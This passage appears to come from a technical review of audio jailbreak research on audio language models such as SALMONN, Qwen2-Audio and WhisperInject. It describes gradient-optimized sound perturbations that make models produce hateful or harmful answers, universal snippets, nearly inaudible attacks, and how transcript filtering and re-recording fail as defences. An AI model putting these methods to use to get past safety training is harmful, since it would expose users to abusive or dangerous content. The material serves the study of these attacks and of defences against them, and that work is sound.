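Many attacks optimize for one fixed opening, but this loss covers 66 different hateful sentences. Their probabilities add up to at most 1, so the loss is lowest when each sentence has a probability of 1/66. The search therefore favours sounds that make a range of hateful sentences more likely. *AudioJailbreak* (2025), a later attack, aims for universality more directly by averaging the loss over a set of prompts that users might speak.

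Gupta and colleagues ran 178 optimizations. Their test set had 140 requests that the model refused without a perturbation, in seven categories including hate speech, violence and illegal activity. Many tests used only the hate-related requests. The success rates in their tables are all multiples of one-sixtieth, so this subset probably held 60 requests, which would give a rate near 30% a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. They also checked whether a perturbation damaged the model's reasoning, using 20 easy science questions that it had answered correctly.

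The team used Mixtral, an open language model, to label each answer as toxic or refused, and also checked answers by hand. Mixtral was instructed to count rudeness, bias, misinformation and political opinion as toxic, along with dangerous guidance, so an answer that insulted the user and gave no help with the request would count as a success.

### Spread across requests and carriers

The best perturbation succeeded on 65% of requests in the category closest to the training sentences. Averages are a better guide, because that figure is the best of many runs and the team also chose the search length that worked best for each carrier. Across the starting sounds, success averaged 35% to 36% on hate-related requests, about 19% on requests involving violence or sexual content, and 14% on those involving illegal activity. The perturbations also worked on subjects that the training sentences did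 not cover, though less often.

The model still reasoned fairly well under the perturbations, so they had not simply broken it. In a line fitted to all the runs, its score on the science questions is 94.8% minus 0.18 times the attack success rate. A perturbation with a 60% success rate would leave the score at about 84%, or about 17 of 20 questions correct instead of 19.

To find a perturbation that worked across carriers as well as requests, Gupta and colleagues optimized a one-second snippet, p, to play before the carrier. They averaged the loss over a set B of carriers:

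L_total(p) = (1/|B|) Σ L(p ∥ x), over every x in B

The symbol ∥ means that p comes first and the unaltered carrier x follows. Snippets were trained on four carriers and tested in front of the fifth, with each carrier serving as the test once. Success rates ranged from 20% to 36.7% and averaged 28.3%. A snippet trained on all five carriers and played alone reached 40%. It was trained on one more carrier than the others, so playing it alone may not explain the whole difference.

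The universal snippet also produced highly toxic answers to 14 of 24 harmless prompts, including an empty prompt and prompts in other languages. This matters for voice products in which an attacker controls the sound but not the text prompt. It also complicates the idea of a misaligned region, because a perturbation that only switched off refusal should not cause abusive answers to harmless prompts. At least part of the effect must be to make toxic text more likely, and the judge's broad definition of success does not separate this from a loss of refusal.

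Random changes to a recording carry over from one request to another much less well. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) looked for combinations of random audio changes that would work on every request, and the best succeeded on 5% of requests to Gemini Flash and 8% to Gemini Pro. Those are different models from SALMONN, but Gupta and colleagues found a similar contrast within SALMONN, where random noise had a success rate of 8% before optimization and more than 30% after it.

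When the search started from silence, the success rate never passed 10%. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the search needs some initial structure in the sound. But the cause may simply be a weak gradient. The energies in a spectrogram depend on the square of the amplitude, so when the amplitude is exactly zero, a tiny change to a sample barely affects them and the gradient provides little guidance. The nearly flat loss in this run is consistent with that explanation.

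Tighter limits on the perturbation did not consistently weaken the attack. With the boy's question as the carrier, the success rate was 33.3% without a limit and 56.7% at an ε of 0.001, which Gupta and colleagues describe as inaudible. An ideal search would do at least as well on the training loss without a limit, because it could still choose any perturbation that the limit allows. But a lower loss need not bring more successful jailbreaks, because the loss measures the probability of 66 hateful sentences, while the test measures answers to requests. Across all the runs with a limit on ε, the average success rate was 17.7%.

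### Hateful words in the transcripts

Whisper has an encoder and a decoder that writes a transcript. SALMONN uses only the encoder, but Gupta and colleagues ran the full Whisper model on their perturbed recordings as each search progressed.

When Gupta and colleagues set no limit on the perturbation, the transcripts drifted towards the subject of the training sentences. The song's transcript began as its lyric, "Perfect love", and became a first-person declaration of bigotry. The boy's question about mountains became a statement about hatred in the world. Many transcripts began with "I", and jumps in the success rate often coincided with especially offensive wording. They conclude that the strongest perturbations encode hateful first-person speech that listeners cannot make out, and that this speech gives the model a toxic persona.

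The result favours the hidden-speech explanation. The loss rewarded hateful answers and did not require the sound to contain words, so if the perturbations had worked in some way unrelated to speech, their transcripts would probably not have resembled the training sentences.

A transcript of noise is unreliable evidence, though, because Whisper often hallucinates words. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) gave a later version of Whisper 301,317 clips without speech, and it produced words for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up about 35% of these hallucinations, probably because Whisper was trained on video captions. "You" was also among the most common, and Gupta and colleagues got that transcript throughout the run that began with silence. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper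 via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) also describes such errors as systematic. Hallucination can explain why noise yields fluent English, but not why the wording moved from song lyrics to hate as the search progressed.

Another difficulty is that SALMONN's language model never receives the transcript, only vectors from the projector, which draw on both encoders. Whisper's decoder may turn a vague resemblance to speech into a complete sentence that the language model has no access to. The final stage of the song's run suggests that the transcript doesn't always reflect the perturbation's effect on the language model. Gupta and colleagues list the longest search as the most effective for the song, yet by then the transcript had changed from bigotry to a harmless "I'm thinking about it", repeated.

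Quieter perturbations give stronger evidence that hidden words don't fully explain the attacks. Under limits meant to keep the changes inaudible, the transcripts stayed correct and the sound labels from BEATs did not change, but the attacks still succeeded in 7% to 40% of cases. The results at the low end show little because they are no better than unoptimized noise, but the high end is five times the rate for noise.

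This does not rule out every form of hidden speech. A transcript leaves out tone of voice, and a few sound labels give only a coarse summary of what BEATs detects. A perturbation can also carry a signal that corresponds to no spoken word. *Muting Whisper* (2024), which introduced the kind of universal snippet that Gupta and colleagues adapted, describes a short sound that makes Whisper write nothing by acting like the internal marker that ends a transcript. SALMONN may respond to comparable signals, or the quiet perturbations may move its internal state across a refusal boundary without any hidden message. Gupta and colleagues' logs are not enough to distinguish these possibilities, because they cover the encoders' output and the final answers but not the states in between.

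One way to examine the gap is to look at the projector's output. In *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate*, Ògúnrèmí, Manning and colleagues (2025) matched each of the projector's output vectors to the closest word vector in the language model's vocabulary. In a larger version of SALMONN, more than 90% of the matches were English, even when the speech was in another language, and they often reflected the meaning of the spoken word. Running this comparison on perturbed recordings could show whether hateful words reach the language model. But if no hateful words turned up, the result would be hard to interpret, because the method accounted for at most half of the words in ordinary speech across the three models they studied.

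However they work, the quiet perturbations make transcript filtering a weaker safeguard. A filter would still catch a harmful request spoken aloud, but it would miss a perturbation that leaves the transcript correct. Gupta and colleagues conclude that transcript filtering is not a reliable way to detect these attacks. Barański and colleagues found that Whisper occasionally invents obscene sentences from ordinary noise, so a filter could also raise false alarms.

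### Losses from re-recording and filtering

Gupta and colleagues degraded nine of their perturbed recordings in four ways. They re-recorded the sound in a quiet room with an iPhone 12 held four centimetres away. They also silenced short stretches of the audio, removed frequencies outside a chosen band, and applied a simple noise-removal program. Before degradation, the nine recordings had an average success rate of 30.0%.

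| Treatment | Average success afterwards | Average change, in points | Range of changes, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-recording | 12.8% | −17.2 | −43.3 to −6.7 |
| Noise removal | 20.6% | −9.4 | −28.3 to +5.0 |
| Short silences | 22.8% | −7.2 | −25.0 to +5.0 |
| Band filtering | 31.5% | +1.5 | −8.3 to +16.7 |

Re-recording was the only treatment that weakened every perturbation, and it brought the average success rate close to the 8% that unoptimized noise had reached. The quiet perturbation that had succeeded 56.7% of the time fell to 13.3%. The two snippets trained on several carriers lost less, falling from 25.0% to 18.3% and from 23.3% to 10.0%. Training across carriers may have made them more robust to re-recording, but two snippets are too few to tell.

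The other treatments gave uneven results. Noise removal cut the success of the unrestricted song perturbation from 40.0% to 11.7% but barely affected the one based on the boy's question. Band filtering raised the attack's success about as often as it lowered it. Each test used only about 60 requests, so changes of a few percentage points could easily be chance. None of the treatments would be a dependable defence alone, even against perturbations that weren't trained to withstand them.

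### A weakly trained target

SALMONN was easy to attack. In *Jailbreak-AudioBench* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), the 7B version gave harmful answers to 31.4% of openly harmful spoken questions with no attack, compared with 0.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio on a smaller sample. Adding crowd noise raised SALMONN's rate by 16 points, and adding white noise raised it by 7. The same additions made Qwen2-Audio slightly safer, so not all audio language models share SALMONN's sensitivity to noise. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 7.1% for ten open models on plain harmful speech, though with different requests and a different judge.

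Gupta and colleagues chose requests that the model had refused, so this weak baseline does not directly inflate their figures. But those refusals may have been easy to overcome, and a perturbation that overcomes them may fail against a model with more safety training. The evidence that the attack works across carriers comes from only five recordings, all containing a human voice. The transcripts may also have been hateful because the training sentences were. A search aimed at another kind of harm might produce different hidden content, or none that Whisper could transcribe.

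Gupta and colleagues ask whether audio jailbreaks transfer between models better than image jailbreaks do, since audio can carry language. If the perturbations act as hidden speech, other models that understand English should also respond to them. Later results on newer open models give this idea limited support. Using a different method, *GRM* (2026) computed perturbations for each of four models and found that they usually succeeded less often on the other three. Perturbations from Qwen2.5-Omni were a partial exception. They succeeded about 70% of the time on two other models, but they also distorted the speech enough to cause many more transcription errors.

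## Qwen2-Audio: which parts of a perturbation carry the attack

Qwen2-Audio is a better model than SALMONN for finding out what a perturbation needs to work, because SALMONN's refusals are weak. In *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026; not the Chen group that studied hijacking) gave Qwen2-Audio 520 spoken requests from AdvBench, a public list of harmful instructions. The model gave harmful answers to 0.8% of the clean recordings and 76.7% of the perturbed ones. That gap was wide enough for the team to remove pieces of each perturbation and see whether the attack still worked.

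### AdvWave and AdvWave-P

The attack they analyzed is derived from one designed for models such as SpeechGPT, whose discrete tokens leave an attacker no gradient to follow. *AdvWave* (Kang, Xu and Li, 2025) therefore searches in two steps. The first ignores the sound and finds tokens that make the chosen answer likely when placed after the request's own tokens. The second computes a waveform whose feature vectors are close to the codebook entries for those tokens, which gives a usable gradient because the distance to an entry changes smoothly. Attacks on models that pass continuous features to the language model, such as Qwen2-Audio, don't need this two-step search.

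AdvWave adds a short sound after the request and leaves the spoken words unchanged. With this sound added, SpeechGPT gave harmful answers to 60% of the AdvBench requests, Qwen2-Audio to 88% and LLaMA-Omni, another open model, to 75%, as judged by a language model. The rates for unaltered speech were 5%, 1.5% and 52%. The attack worked better when its target opening resembled the way the model normally starts an answer than when every request had the same target. That fits the explanation that these attacks work partly by forcing the opening of the answer.

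AdvWave-P, the variant in the audit, perturbs the whole recording instead of appending a sound. Chen and colleagues credit it to *ALMGuard* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly about a defence. Each request gets its own perturbation, with an ε of 0.01 (a peak of −40 dBFS).

The 76.7% comes from GPT-4o-mini as judge. To check it, one member of the team labelled 120 answers to perturbed recordings without knowing which condition they came from. The judge had missed 13 of the 99 answers that the annotator counted as jailbreaks, a miss rate of 0.131, and wrongly flagged 2 of the other 21, a false-alarm rate of 0.095. Correcting for both errors gives

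(0.767 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095 − 0.131) ≈ 0.87

Other checks gave lower success rates. On a subset of 50 requests, the success rate was 64% under a stricter judge and 76% under GPT-4o-mini. When the model sampled its answers instead of always choosing the most probable token, success ranged from 56% to 75% over three runs. The attack clearly works on Qwen2-Audio, but its success rate is uncertain by ten points or more.

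### Removing one band at a time

Chen and colleagues applied a short-time Fourier transform to each perturbation, which produces a grid of how strongly each frequency is present at each moment. They set the cells in one frequency band to zero, turned the grid back into sound and added it to the original speech. With mₖ equal to 0 inside band k and 1 elsewhere, the altered recording is

x̃ₖ = x + STFT⁻¹( mₖ · STFT(δ) )

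These results come from removing the band from the perturbation alone. A filter in a real product would also remove it from the speech, so the results do not measure how well such a filter would work.

| Band removed | Share of the perturbation's energy | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0–344 Hz | 10% | 24% |
| 382–725 Hz | 9% | 17% |
| 764–1,117 Hz | 7% | 29% |
| 1,162–1,656 Hz | 10% | 14% |
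| 1,722–2,455 Hz | 11% | 11% |
| 2,554–3,640 Hz | 15% | 7% |
| 3,786–5,396 Hz | 15% | 9% |
| 5,613–8,000 Hz | 24% | 5% |

The attack depends on all eight frequency bands of the perturbation. Removing any one band cut success from 76.7% to 29% or less, and removing the top band, above 5.6 kHz, cut it to 5.4%. With only one band kept, success was 2% or less, whichever band it was. In a smaller run on 50 requests, success was 8% with six bands, 28% with seven and 80% with all eight.

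The ranking could also simply reflect how much of the perturbation's energy each band holds. The bands are equally wide on the mel scale, so the higher ones cover more hertz and tend to hold more energy. Ranking the bands by energy gives the same order as ranking them by damage, except for two swaps of adjacent bands (a rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement). Removing the top band removes about a quarter of the perturbation's energy, which alone could explain why it ranks first.

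### What the controls leave of the top band

Chen and colleagues redrew the bands to separate the effect of a band's frequency from the effect of its energy. With eight bands of equal energy, removing any one left the attack's success rate between 7% and 16%, a much narrower spread than in the table. With eight bands of equal width in hertz, removing any one left it at 30% or less. A different judge scored these runs, so the success rates are not strictly comparable with those in the table, but no single band stands out as carrying the attack.

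One result still suggests that the attack depends on a particular frequency range. When Chen and colleagues divided the perturbation's spectrum into 16 bands of equal energy, removing the band from 7,520 to 7,960 Hz reduced the attack's success rate the most, to 10%. This band held only 6.5% of the energy and lies just below 8 kHz, the highest frequency that audio sampled at 16 kHz can represent. They treat the result as unresolved because they did not test the removal of random regions of matching size and energy at this resolution.

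The experiment with the original eight bands did include such a control, which compared removing each band with removing scattered cells of the same number and total energy. Removing a whole band always reduced attack success more than removing scattered cells, and the difference was largest for the low bands. It was small for the top bands because both kinds of removal brought success close to zero.

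For each band, the team also turned down the volume of the whole perturbation until it had lost as much energy as the band contained. This had almost no effect, and the attack's success rate stayed between 75% and 79%. However, this is not an even comparison with removing the band. Removing a band with energy share e changes the perturbation by √e of its original size, while turning the volume down changes it by only 1 − √(1 − e). For the top band, those figures are 0.49 and 0.13.

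Even so, the volume test is hard to reconcile with a model like the earlier toy example, in which each sample contributes a small effect and these effects add up. In such a model, the contributions of the eight bands sum to the total, so at least one band contributes an eighth of it or less. Removing that band should do no more harm than turning the whole perturbation down by 13%, which left about three-quarters of the attacks working. But removing any one band left fewer than a third working. Qwen2-Audio seems to respond to the bands in combination, so a perturbation loses most of its effect when any substantial part is missing.

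### Attacks computed within a smaller space

A finished perturbation may need all its parts even if an attacker could have built a different one from fewer parts. Chen and colleagues tested this in a pilot on 20 requests by recomputing the perturbation with only some frequencies available. The success rate was 95% with the full spectrum, 25% with only the top band, 0% with only the least important band and 40% with both bands. When they allowed about half the frequencies, chosen at random, success averaged 86%. The search needed enough frequencies to work with, but it did not seem to matter much which ones.

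Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Tokens Suffice*, found a similar pattern in time. They divided each recording into stretches, one for each vector the audio encoder produces. They call these vectors audio tokens, although they aren't quantized. In Qwen3-Omni, a newer open model, recordings averaged 60 tokens, and the ten with the largest gradients held about 92% of the gradient energy summed over the search. They then limited each step of the search to the stretches for the quarter of tokens with the largest gradients. A judge counted 86% of answers as harmful, compared with 87% when each step could change the whole recording. With a tenth of the tokens, the rate was still 67%.

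When Fang and colleagues computed a perturbation over the whole recording and then kept only the quarter with the largest gradients, the attack failed, with only 1% of answers harmful. A gradient shows where the next change would help most, not which existing changes the attack relies on.

The title slightly overstates the result. Fang and colleagues chose the top quarter again at each step, so the changes could eventually cover much more than a quarter of the recording. Restricting the changes also weakened the attack more in Qwen2.5-Omni, where harmful answers fell from 65% to 53%. The perturbations were not especially faint, with an SNR of about 21 to 22 dB, compared with the 62 to 68 dB that Peri and colleagues reported for older and less thoroughly trained models.

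*GRM* gives stronger evidence that particular frequencies matter. It adds universal perturbations to the spectrogram instead of the waveform. The method ranks the 128 mel bands by how much changing each one would help the attack relative to how much it would disturb transcription, then perturbs only the highest-ranked bands. On 104 test requests to Qwen2-Audio, this succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 83% for an equal number of random bands and 79% for all 128 bands.

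Allowing more bands cannot make the best possible perturbation worse, because the search could leave the extra bands untouched. The lower figure for all 128 bands must therefore come from the search itself or from a poorer fit to new requests. The advantage of selected over random bands was ten requests out of 104. Limiting the number of bands had a clearer effect on how well the model transcribed ordinary speech. Its word error rate was 3.0% with no perturbation, 3.6% with selected bands, 4.1% with random bands and 13.7% with all 128.

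*GRM* also reports a much higher baseline than the audit. Unaltered requests from the same AdvBench list drew harmful answers from Qwen2-Audio 19% of the time in *GRM*, compared with 0.8% in the audit. The studies used different synthetic voices and different judges, and either could explain the gap. The success rates of 92% in one study and 77% in the other therefore do not show which attack is stronger.

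Chen and colleagues tried the *GRM* selection rule on AdvWave-P in a pilot with 20 requests. Perturbations confined to the selected frequencies succeeded 75% of the time, at the bottom of the 75% to 95% range for random selections of the same total width. When the researchers instead removed the frequencies that ALMGuard uses for its defensive signal, the attack succeeded 15% of the time, about the same as when they removed random ones. They call both tests inconclusive, partly because neither method was designed to find the parts an existing attack depends on. The bands selected in *GRM* also differ between models, so they cannot be a weakness common to all audio language models.

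These experiments locate the sensitivity only loosely. Qwen2-Audio and its successors are vulnerable at many combinations of times and frequencies, and a search restricted from the start can often find one that satisfies the restriction. Mądry and colleagues' image experiments suggest the same, since repeated searches found many different perturbations that worked about equally well. A defence that removes one region might stop perturbations computed without accounting for that defence, but an adaptive attack could search the remaining regions.

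### How deep in the network the effect appears

For the audit, Chen and colleagues also averaged the activation vectors over the audio positions at each of the language model's 32 layers, and measured how far each average moved when they removed a band from the perturbation. They wanted to know whether the removals that moved the averages furthest were also the ones that stopped the attack.

Across the eight bands, the correlation between the two rose from 0.57 at the projector to 0.88 at layer 30. This is weak evidence because there are only eight points, and leaving out one band could change the result noticeably. Random curves with the same smoothness also produced a comparable rise often enough that the result could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.18). Energy further complicates the comparison, since a band with more energy tends both to move the state further and to matter more to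 the attack.

The team therefore fitted a regression to individual requests, using the 399 on which the full attack had succeeded:

log odds(removing band k stops the attack) = α + β log E + γΔ + u

E is the band's energy in that request's perturbation, Δ is the normalized displacement at the layer, and u accounts for some requests being easier to attack than others. γ measures the association that remains after these adjustments. It was 0.63 at the projector and 0.93 at layer 30, and the 95% interval for the difference was 0.11 to 0.51. These are regression coefficients, not correlations, so a one-unit larger displacement goes with odds about 1.9 times as high at the projector and 2.5 times as high at layer 30.

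The association did not grow steadily with depth. Its average over the late layers was 0.52, below its value at the projector. Chen and colleagues chose layer 30 for the comparison in advance, so they did not pick it for its high value, but a single late layer is weak evidence that the jailbreak forms deep in the network.

Activation patching, which copies internal states from one run into another, can test causation more directly. The team used recordings with a band removed from the perturbation, and at one layer replaced the states at the audio positions with those from the full attack. If that layer's audio states carried the attack, the jailbreak should return. It returned in 83% of cases at the projector, 33% at layer 12, 8% at layer 16 and none from layer 18 onwards. Patching for a control band gave a similar pattern.

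Patching at the projector unsurprisingly succeeds, because it replaces everything the language model receives from the sound. The failure in later layers is harder to interpret. By then, the positions after the audio, including the one where the answer begins, have already taken in information from the weakened version in the earlier layers, and a late patch cannot undo that. The attack's effect may have moved to those positions by the middle of the network, or it may build up over many layers. With 12 recordings per layer, a true restoration rate as high as 26% could also have produced no successes. The experiment does not identify a causal layer, and Chen and colleagues do not claim it does.

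The differences between clean and perturbed states don't reveal a misaligned region either. A simple probe separated the two perfectly at every sampled layer, but a classifier given only the spectrogram did just as well, so the probe may have detected traces of the noise. In a t-SNE plot in *GRM*, perturbed requests to Qwen2-Audio form a compact cluster away from the clean harmful ones. But the perturbed requests all carry the same perturbation, which could be enough to cluster them whether or not the model complies.

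### A refusal measurement still to be made

One possible next step that Chen and colleagues list is to measure whether the perturbation lowers the refusal-direction coordinate that Foo and Lee removed from clean speech in other models. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have done this for AdvWave-P.

The closest measurements are of other kinds of jailbreak. Liao and colleagues measured refusal probabilities in Qwen2-Audio, but their attacks did not include AdvWave-P. Qian and Li (2026), in *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, kept the words of 95 requests fixed and changed only the delivery. Qwen2-Audio gave 4 harmful answers when the voice was neutral and 38 when it was panicked. They also did an exploratory study of the model's internal states, but for expressive speech rather than computed perturbations. The behavioural result still matters for the hidden-speech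 explanation because it shows that a manner of speaking can weaken this model's refusals without any change in wording.

The audit's recordings would suit a refusal readout unusually well because each request has a perturbation that works and several nearly identical ones, each missing a band, that mostly fail. If the attack works by crossing a refusal boundary, the refusal coordinate should be low for the full perturbation and recover in the versions that the model refuses. Most of these versions keep at least 85% of the original perturbation's energy, so they are a closer comparison than random noise. But researchers would first need a direction that has been shown to control refusal in Qwen2-Audio, and Lin and colleagues' attempts to strengthen its refusals did not produce one.

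Fang and colleagues' results offer some evidence on whether forcing an answer's opening is enough to make the answer harmful. On Qwen3-Omni, they varied how probable the target opening had to become before the search stopped. With the strictest requirement, no answer began with a refusal and 87% were harmful. With the loosest, 92% of answers still avoided a refusal, but only 32% were harmful. Avoiding a refusal was evidently not enough, and the longer search must have affected what came next. The test is not decisive, because an answer can avoid stock refusals without starting with the target opening.

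### Transfer and reruns

The audit's second model, LLaMA-Omni, was a poor test because it often gave harmful answers without any attack. It did so for 41% of the clean recordings, compared with 61% of the perturbed ones. Removing a band had an effect of at most about 8 points, and the uncertainty interval for every band included zero. Fang and colleagues also found that the model gave harmful answers to clean speech 49% of the time, and Foo and Lee excluded it from their study because it refused almost nothing. A high success rate on LLaMA-Omni is therefore poor evidence that an attack can overcome safety training.

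Perturbations computed on Qwen2-Audio did not transfer to LLaMA-Omni, or the reverse, in a test on 50 requests. If AdvWave-P hid intelligible English in the sound, some transfer would be likely. But the test is not a strong one, because LLaMA-Omni's high baseline could hide a small effect, and a perturbation computed on a model that barely refuses may have had little refusal to overcome. The weak transfer in *GRM* is stronger evidence, because all four of its models use an encoder from the same version of Whisper. Qwen2.5-Omni was the exception. Its perturbations transferred better, possibly because it was the only model for which the method perturbed all 128 bands.

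Some features of the attack did reproduce within Qwen2-Audio. The team recomputed perturbations for 20 requests from three random starting points, and the top band held the largest share of the energy every time. The team also tested 70 requests from another test set, JailbreakBench, using a different synthetic voice. Removing the top band again weakened the attack the most, and removing the band from 764 to 1,117 Hz weakened it the least.

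The attacks themselves were less dependable. With an ε of 0.005, perturbations succeeded on 84% of 50 requests while the team was computing them, but on only 32% when reloaded in a fresh run. With an ε of 0.02, success fell from 76% to 40%. Chen and colleagues have not found the cause. Because of these drops, they based all their behavioural results on an ε of 0.01. The drops are as large as many that researchers report for defences, even though nobody had filtered or re-recorded the sound.

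Older attacks are also less effective on newer models. When Fang and colleagues ran AdvWave themselves, a judge rated 68% of LLaMA-Omni's answers as harmful, close to the original 75%, but only 45% of Qwen3-Omni's and 4% of Qwen2.5-Omni's. Under Peri and colleagues' attack, none of LLaMA-Omni's answers started with a refusal, but only 34% were harmful, compared with 49% for clean speech. The perturbation apparently made some answers compliant but useless. Reliable measurements therefore require a saved recording, a fresh run of the model and a judge that evaluates the whole answer.

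## WhisperInject: harmful answers from harmless-sounding speech

The Qwen2-Audio experiments mostly perturbed recordings of harmful requests, whereas WhisperInject perturbs a harmless one. Its developers altered a recording of a question about the weather until five open audio language models answered with harmful text. They published the attack in August 2025 and revised the paper in February 2026. The two versions report different success rates and differ in their claims about how well the attack is hidden.

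Earlier attacks had also used harmless carriers. *AudioJailbreak* used ordinary questions, sound effects and music a few months before WhisperInject, and one of Gupta and colleagues' carriers was a boy's question about mountains. WhisperInject differs mainly in its target, a complete harmful answer in the model's own style.

### A target in the model's own words

The first stage finds a harmful answer that the target model itself tends to give. The attacker, who needs white-box access, starts from a harmful request and uses another language model's scores to steer the target model towards complying. The second stage drops the request and, like other white-box attacks, uses gradients to perturb the harmless recording until the model is likely to give the answer from the first stage.

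The first version of the paper tested whether the model's own answers make better targets than harmful answers from AdvBench. Using the model's own answers raised the attack's success rate from 42.0% to 87.0% on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and from 72.5% to 85.5% on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, but lowered it slightly on Phi-4, from 88.4% to 85.5%.

In the developers' plot for one request, the search started at a loss of about 2.0 for the model's own answer and 5.0 for the AdvBench one. If these are averages per token, as their size suggests, the typical token started with a probability of 14% (e⁻²) in the first case and 0.7% (e⁻⁵) in the second. The search had to lower the loss much less for the model's own answer because the model was already more likely to produce that wording.

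The attack is weak evidence for a misaligned region. A question about the weather gives the model nothing to refuse, so the perturbation has to introduce a harmful subject as well as overcome any refusal to discuss it. In the first version's examples, the answers changed in stages. During one search, the model first made a cheerful remark, midway through gave advice about finding a safe place to hide, with food and a flashlight, and later produced the harmful text. The developers picked these examples, but the changes look more like a search gradually approaching a particular text than like refusal switching off.

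### Three judges, three success rates

On JailbreakBench, the revised paper's average success rate across the five models is 46%, 59% or 75%, depending on the judge. These average 60%, which matches the lower end of the 60% to 78% range in the paper's summary. The upper end presumably comes from AdvBench.

One judge, LlamaGuard, is a moderation classifier from Meta that labels text as safe or unsafe. Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that such classifiers detect harmful content, which is different from fulfilling a harmful request, since a toxic answer may give no help and useful instructions may be politely worded. People who checked LlamaGuard's labels for *MultiBreak* (2026) found that it marked many harmless answers as unsafe. That may help explain why it gave WhisperInject a higher success rate than StrongREJECT did.

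StrongREJECT measures how useful an answer would be to someone who wanted the harmful information. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, have a language model decide whether the answer is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0), then rate how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, each from 1 to 5. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write out the full score as

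z = (1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8

The score runs from 0 to 1. On 1,361 answers that people had also rated, it was higher than the human ratings by 0.01 on average, while a search for refusal phrases was higher by 0.48.

Souly and colleagues did not set a pass mark. The WhisperInject developers set theirs at 0.25, and Nguyen and colleagues required more than 0.5. An answer that the judge rates 2 for specificity ("somewhat nonspecific" in the instructions) and 3 for convincingness (neutral) scores (2 + 3 − 2) / 8 = 0.375, so it counts as a jailbreak under the lower pass mark but not the higher one.

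The third judge came from *JailbreakEval* (2024), a toolkit that bundles several evaluators, one of which only searches for refusal phrases. A success rate from the toolkit is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which evaluators ran and how their results were combined.

None of these methods is always the strictest. Nguyen and colleagues tested a text attack that translates requests into less common languages. It succeeded 96.0% of the time according to phrase matching but 2.7% according to a judge using the StrongREJECT criteria. In 31 of the 50 answers they reviewed from one model, the model had only translated the request back into English. But for an attack that wraps requests in science fiction, the success rate was 0% according to a trained classifier and 37% under the StrongREJECT criteria.

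A judge's errors can push the success rate in either direction. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags. Together they give

measured rate / true rate = recall / precision

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges with human labels on 596 answers. A dedicated classifier had a recall of 0.974 and a precision of 0.835, so a true rate of 50% would be measured as about 58%. Three general chat models had recalls between 0.06 and 0.65 and precisions of at least 0.81, so the same rate would be measured as at most about 40%.

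The choice of judge can also change which model looks most vulnerable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an attack that succeeded 40% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 24% on Claude Haiku under a rule-based judge. Under a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 36% for Sonnet and 64% for Haiku. The first version of the WhisperInject paper contains a similar reversal.

| Model | StrongREJECT | LlamaGuard | Human raters |
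|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 87.0% | 91.3% | 82.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 85.5% | 95.7% | 73.9% |
| Phi-4 | 85.5% | 73.9% | 78.3% |

LlamaGuard rated Qwen2.5-Omni-7B the most vulnerable of the three models, while human raters rated it the least vulnerable. The human standard was not especially strict, since an attack counted as a success if its average harmfulness score was at least 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, and the guidelines describe a 3 as potentially dangerous but not specific.

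The sample was also small. The paper's sampling formula gives 23 requests, and the percentages from LlamaGuard and the human raters are all multiples of 1/23, although the discussion of limitations mentions 50 prompts. With 23 requests, one answer changes the rate by 4.3 points. The paper also cites three runs with different random seeds as evidence of reliability, but the success rates it lists for them are identical to those for the three models, so they don't provide separate evidence.

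Another problem is that GPT-4o's scores guided the first-stage search, and GPT-4o also supplied that stage's success rate of 91%. In one example, it gave 10 out of 10 to an answer that only offered help finding accounts to follow, when the request was to create a social media account promoting hate speech. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns that a new attack may seem stronger because it is better at exploiting the judge. The WhisperInject developers reduced this risk by using other judges for the final results.

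The higher success rates on AdvBench may partly reflect its requests. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of its 520 requests ask for bomb-making instructions, and that others are oddly worded. Near-duplicates let one weakness count many times, and a vague request is easier to satisfy with a general answer. JailbreakBench is a shorter list, chosen to cover distinct kinds of misuse. Confirming this explanation would require comparing success rates on AdvBench's duplicated or vague requests with those on the rest.

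### Intelligible speech and audible noise

The first version describes the altered recordings as "perceptually indistinguishable" from the original. The revised summary makes the weaker claim that they "remain intelligible to human listeners", though it still calls the perturbations subtle and the attack covert.

The revised experiments used an ε of 0.2, 20 times the limit that Chen and colleagues used for Qwen2-Audio. This lets the perturbation peak 26 dB higher. The altered speech scored about 0.70 for intelligibility. The first version measured intelligibility with STOI, which compares how the energy in each frequency band rises and falls over short stretches of the clean and altered speech. A score of 1 means the patterns match. The first version also reports how STOI and other measures changed with ε on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B.

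| Stated ε | Largest change reported | SNR | STOI | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.417 | 7.1 dB | 0.935 | 85.5% |
| 0.10 | 0.582 | 3.7 dB | 0.727 | 85.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.729 | 2.0 dB | 0.658 | 88.4% |
| 0.50 | 0.814 | 1.8 dB | 0.674 | 87.0% |

The developers wrote that speech quality suffered noticeably above an ε of 0.10. The revised paper uses an ε of 0.2, and its intelligibility score falls between those in the table for 0.10 and 0.25. At an SNR of 2.0 dB, the perturbation has 63% as much energy as the speech, which is hard to reconcile with an inaudible change.

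The table also contradicts itself if ε limits the change to every sample, because a change of 0.417 exceeds the limit of 0.01. Perhaps the limit applied to something other than the final waveform, or the developers rescaled the audio before measuring it. Without an explanation, the 85.5% success rate in the top row is not good evidence that very quiet perturbations work.

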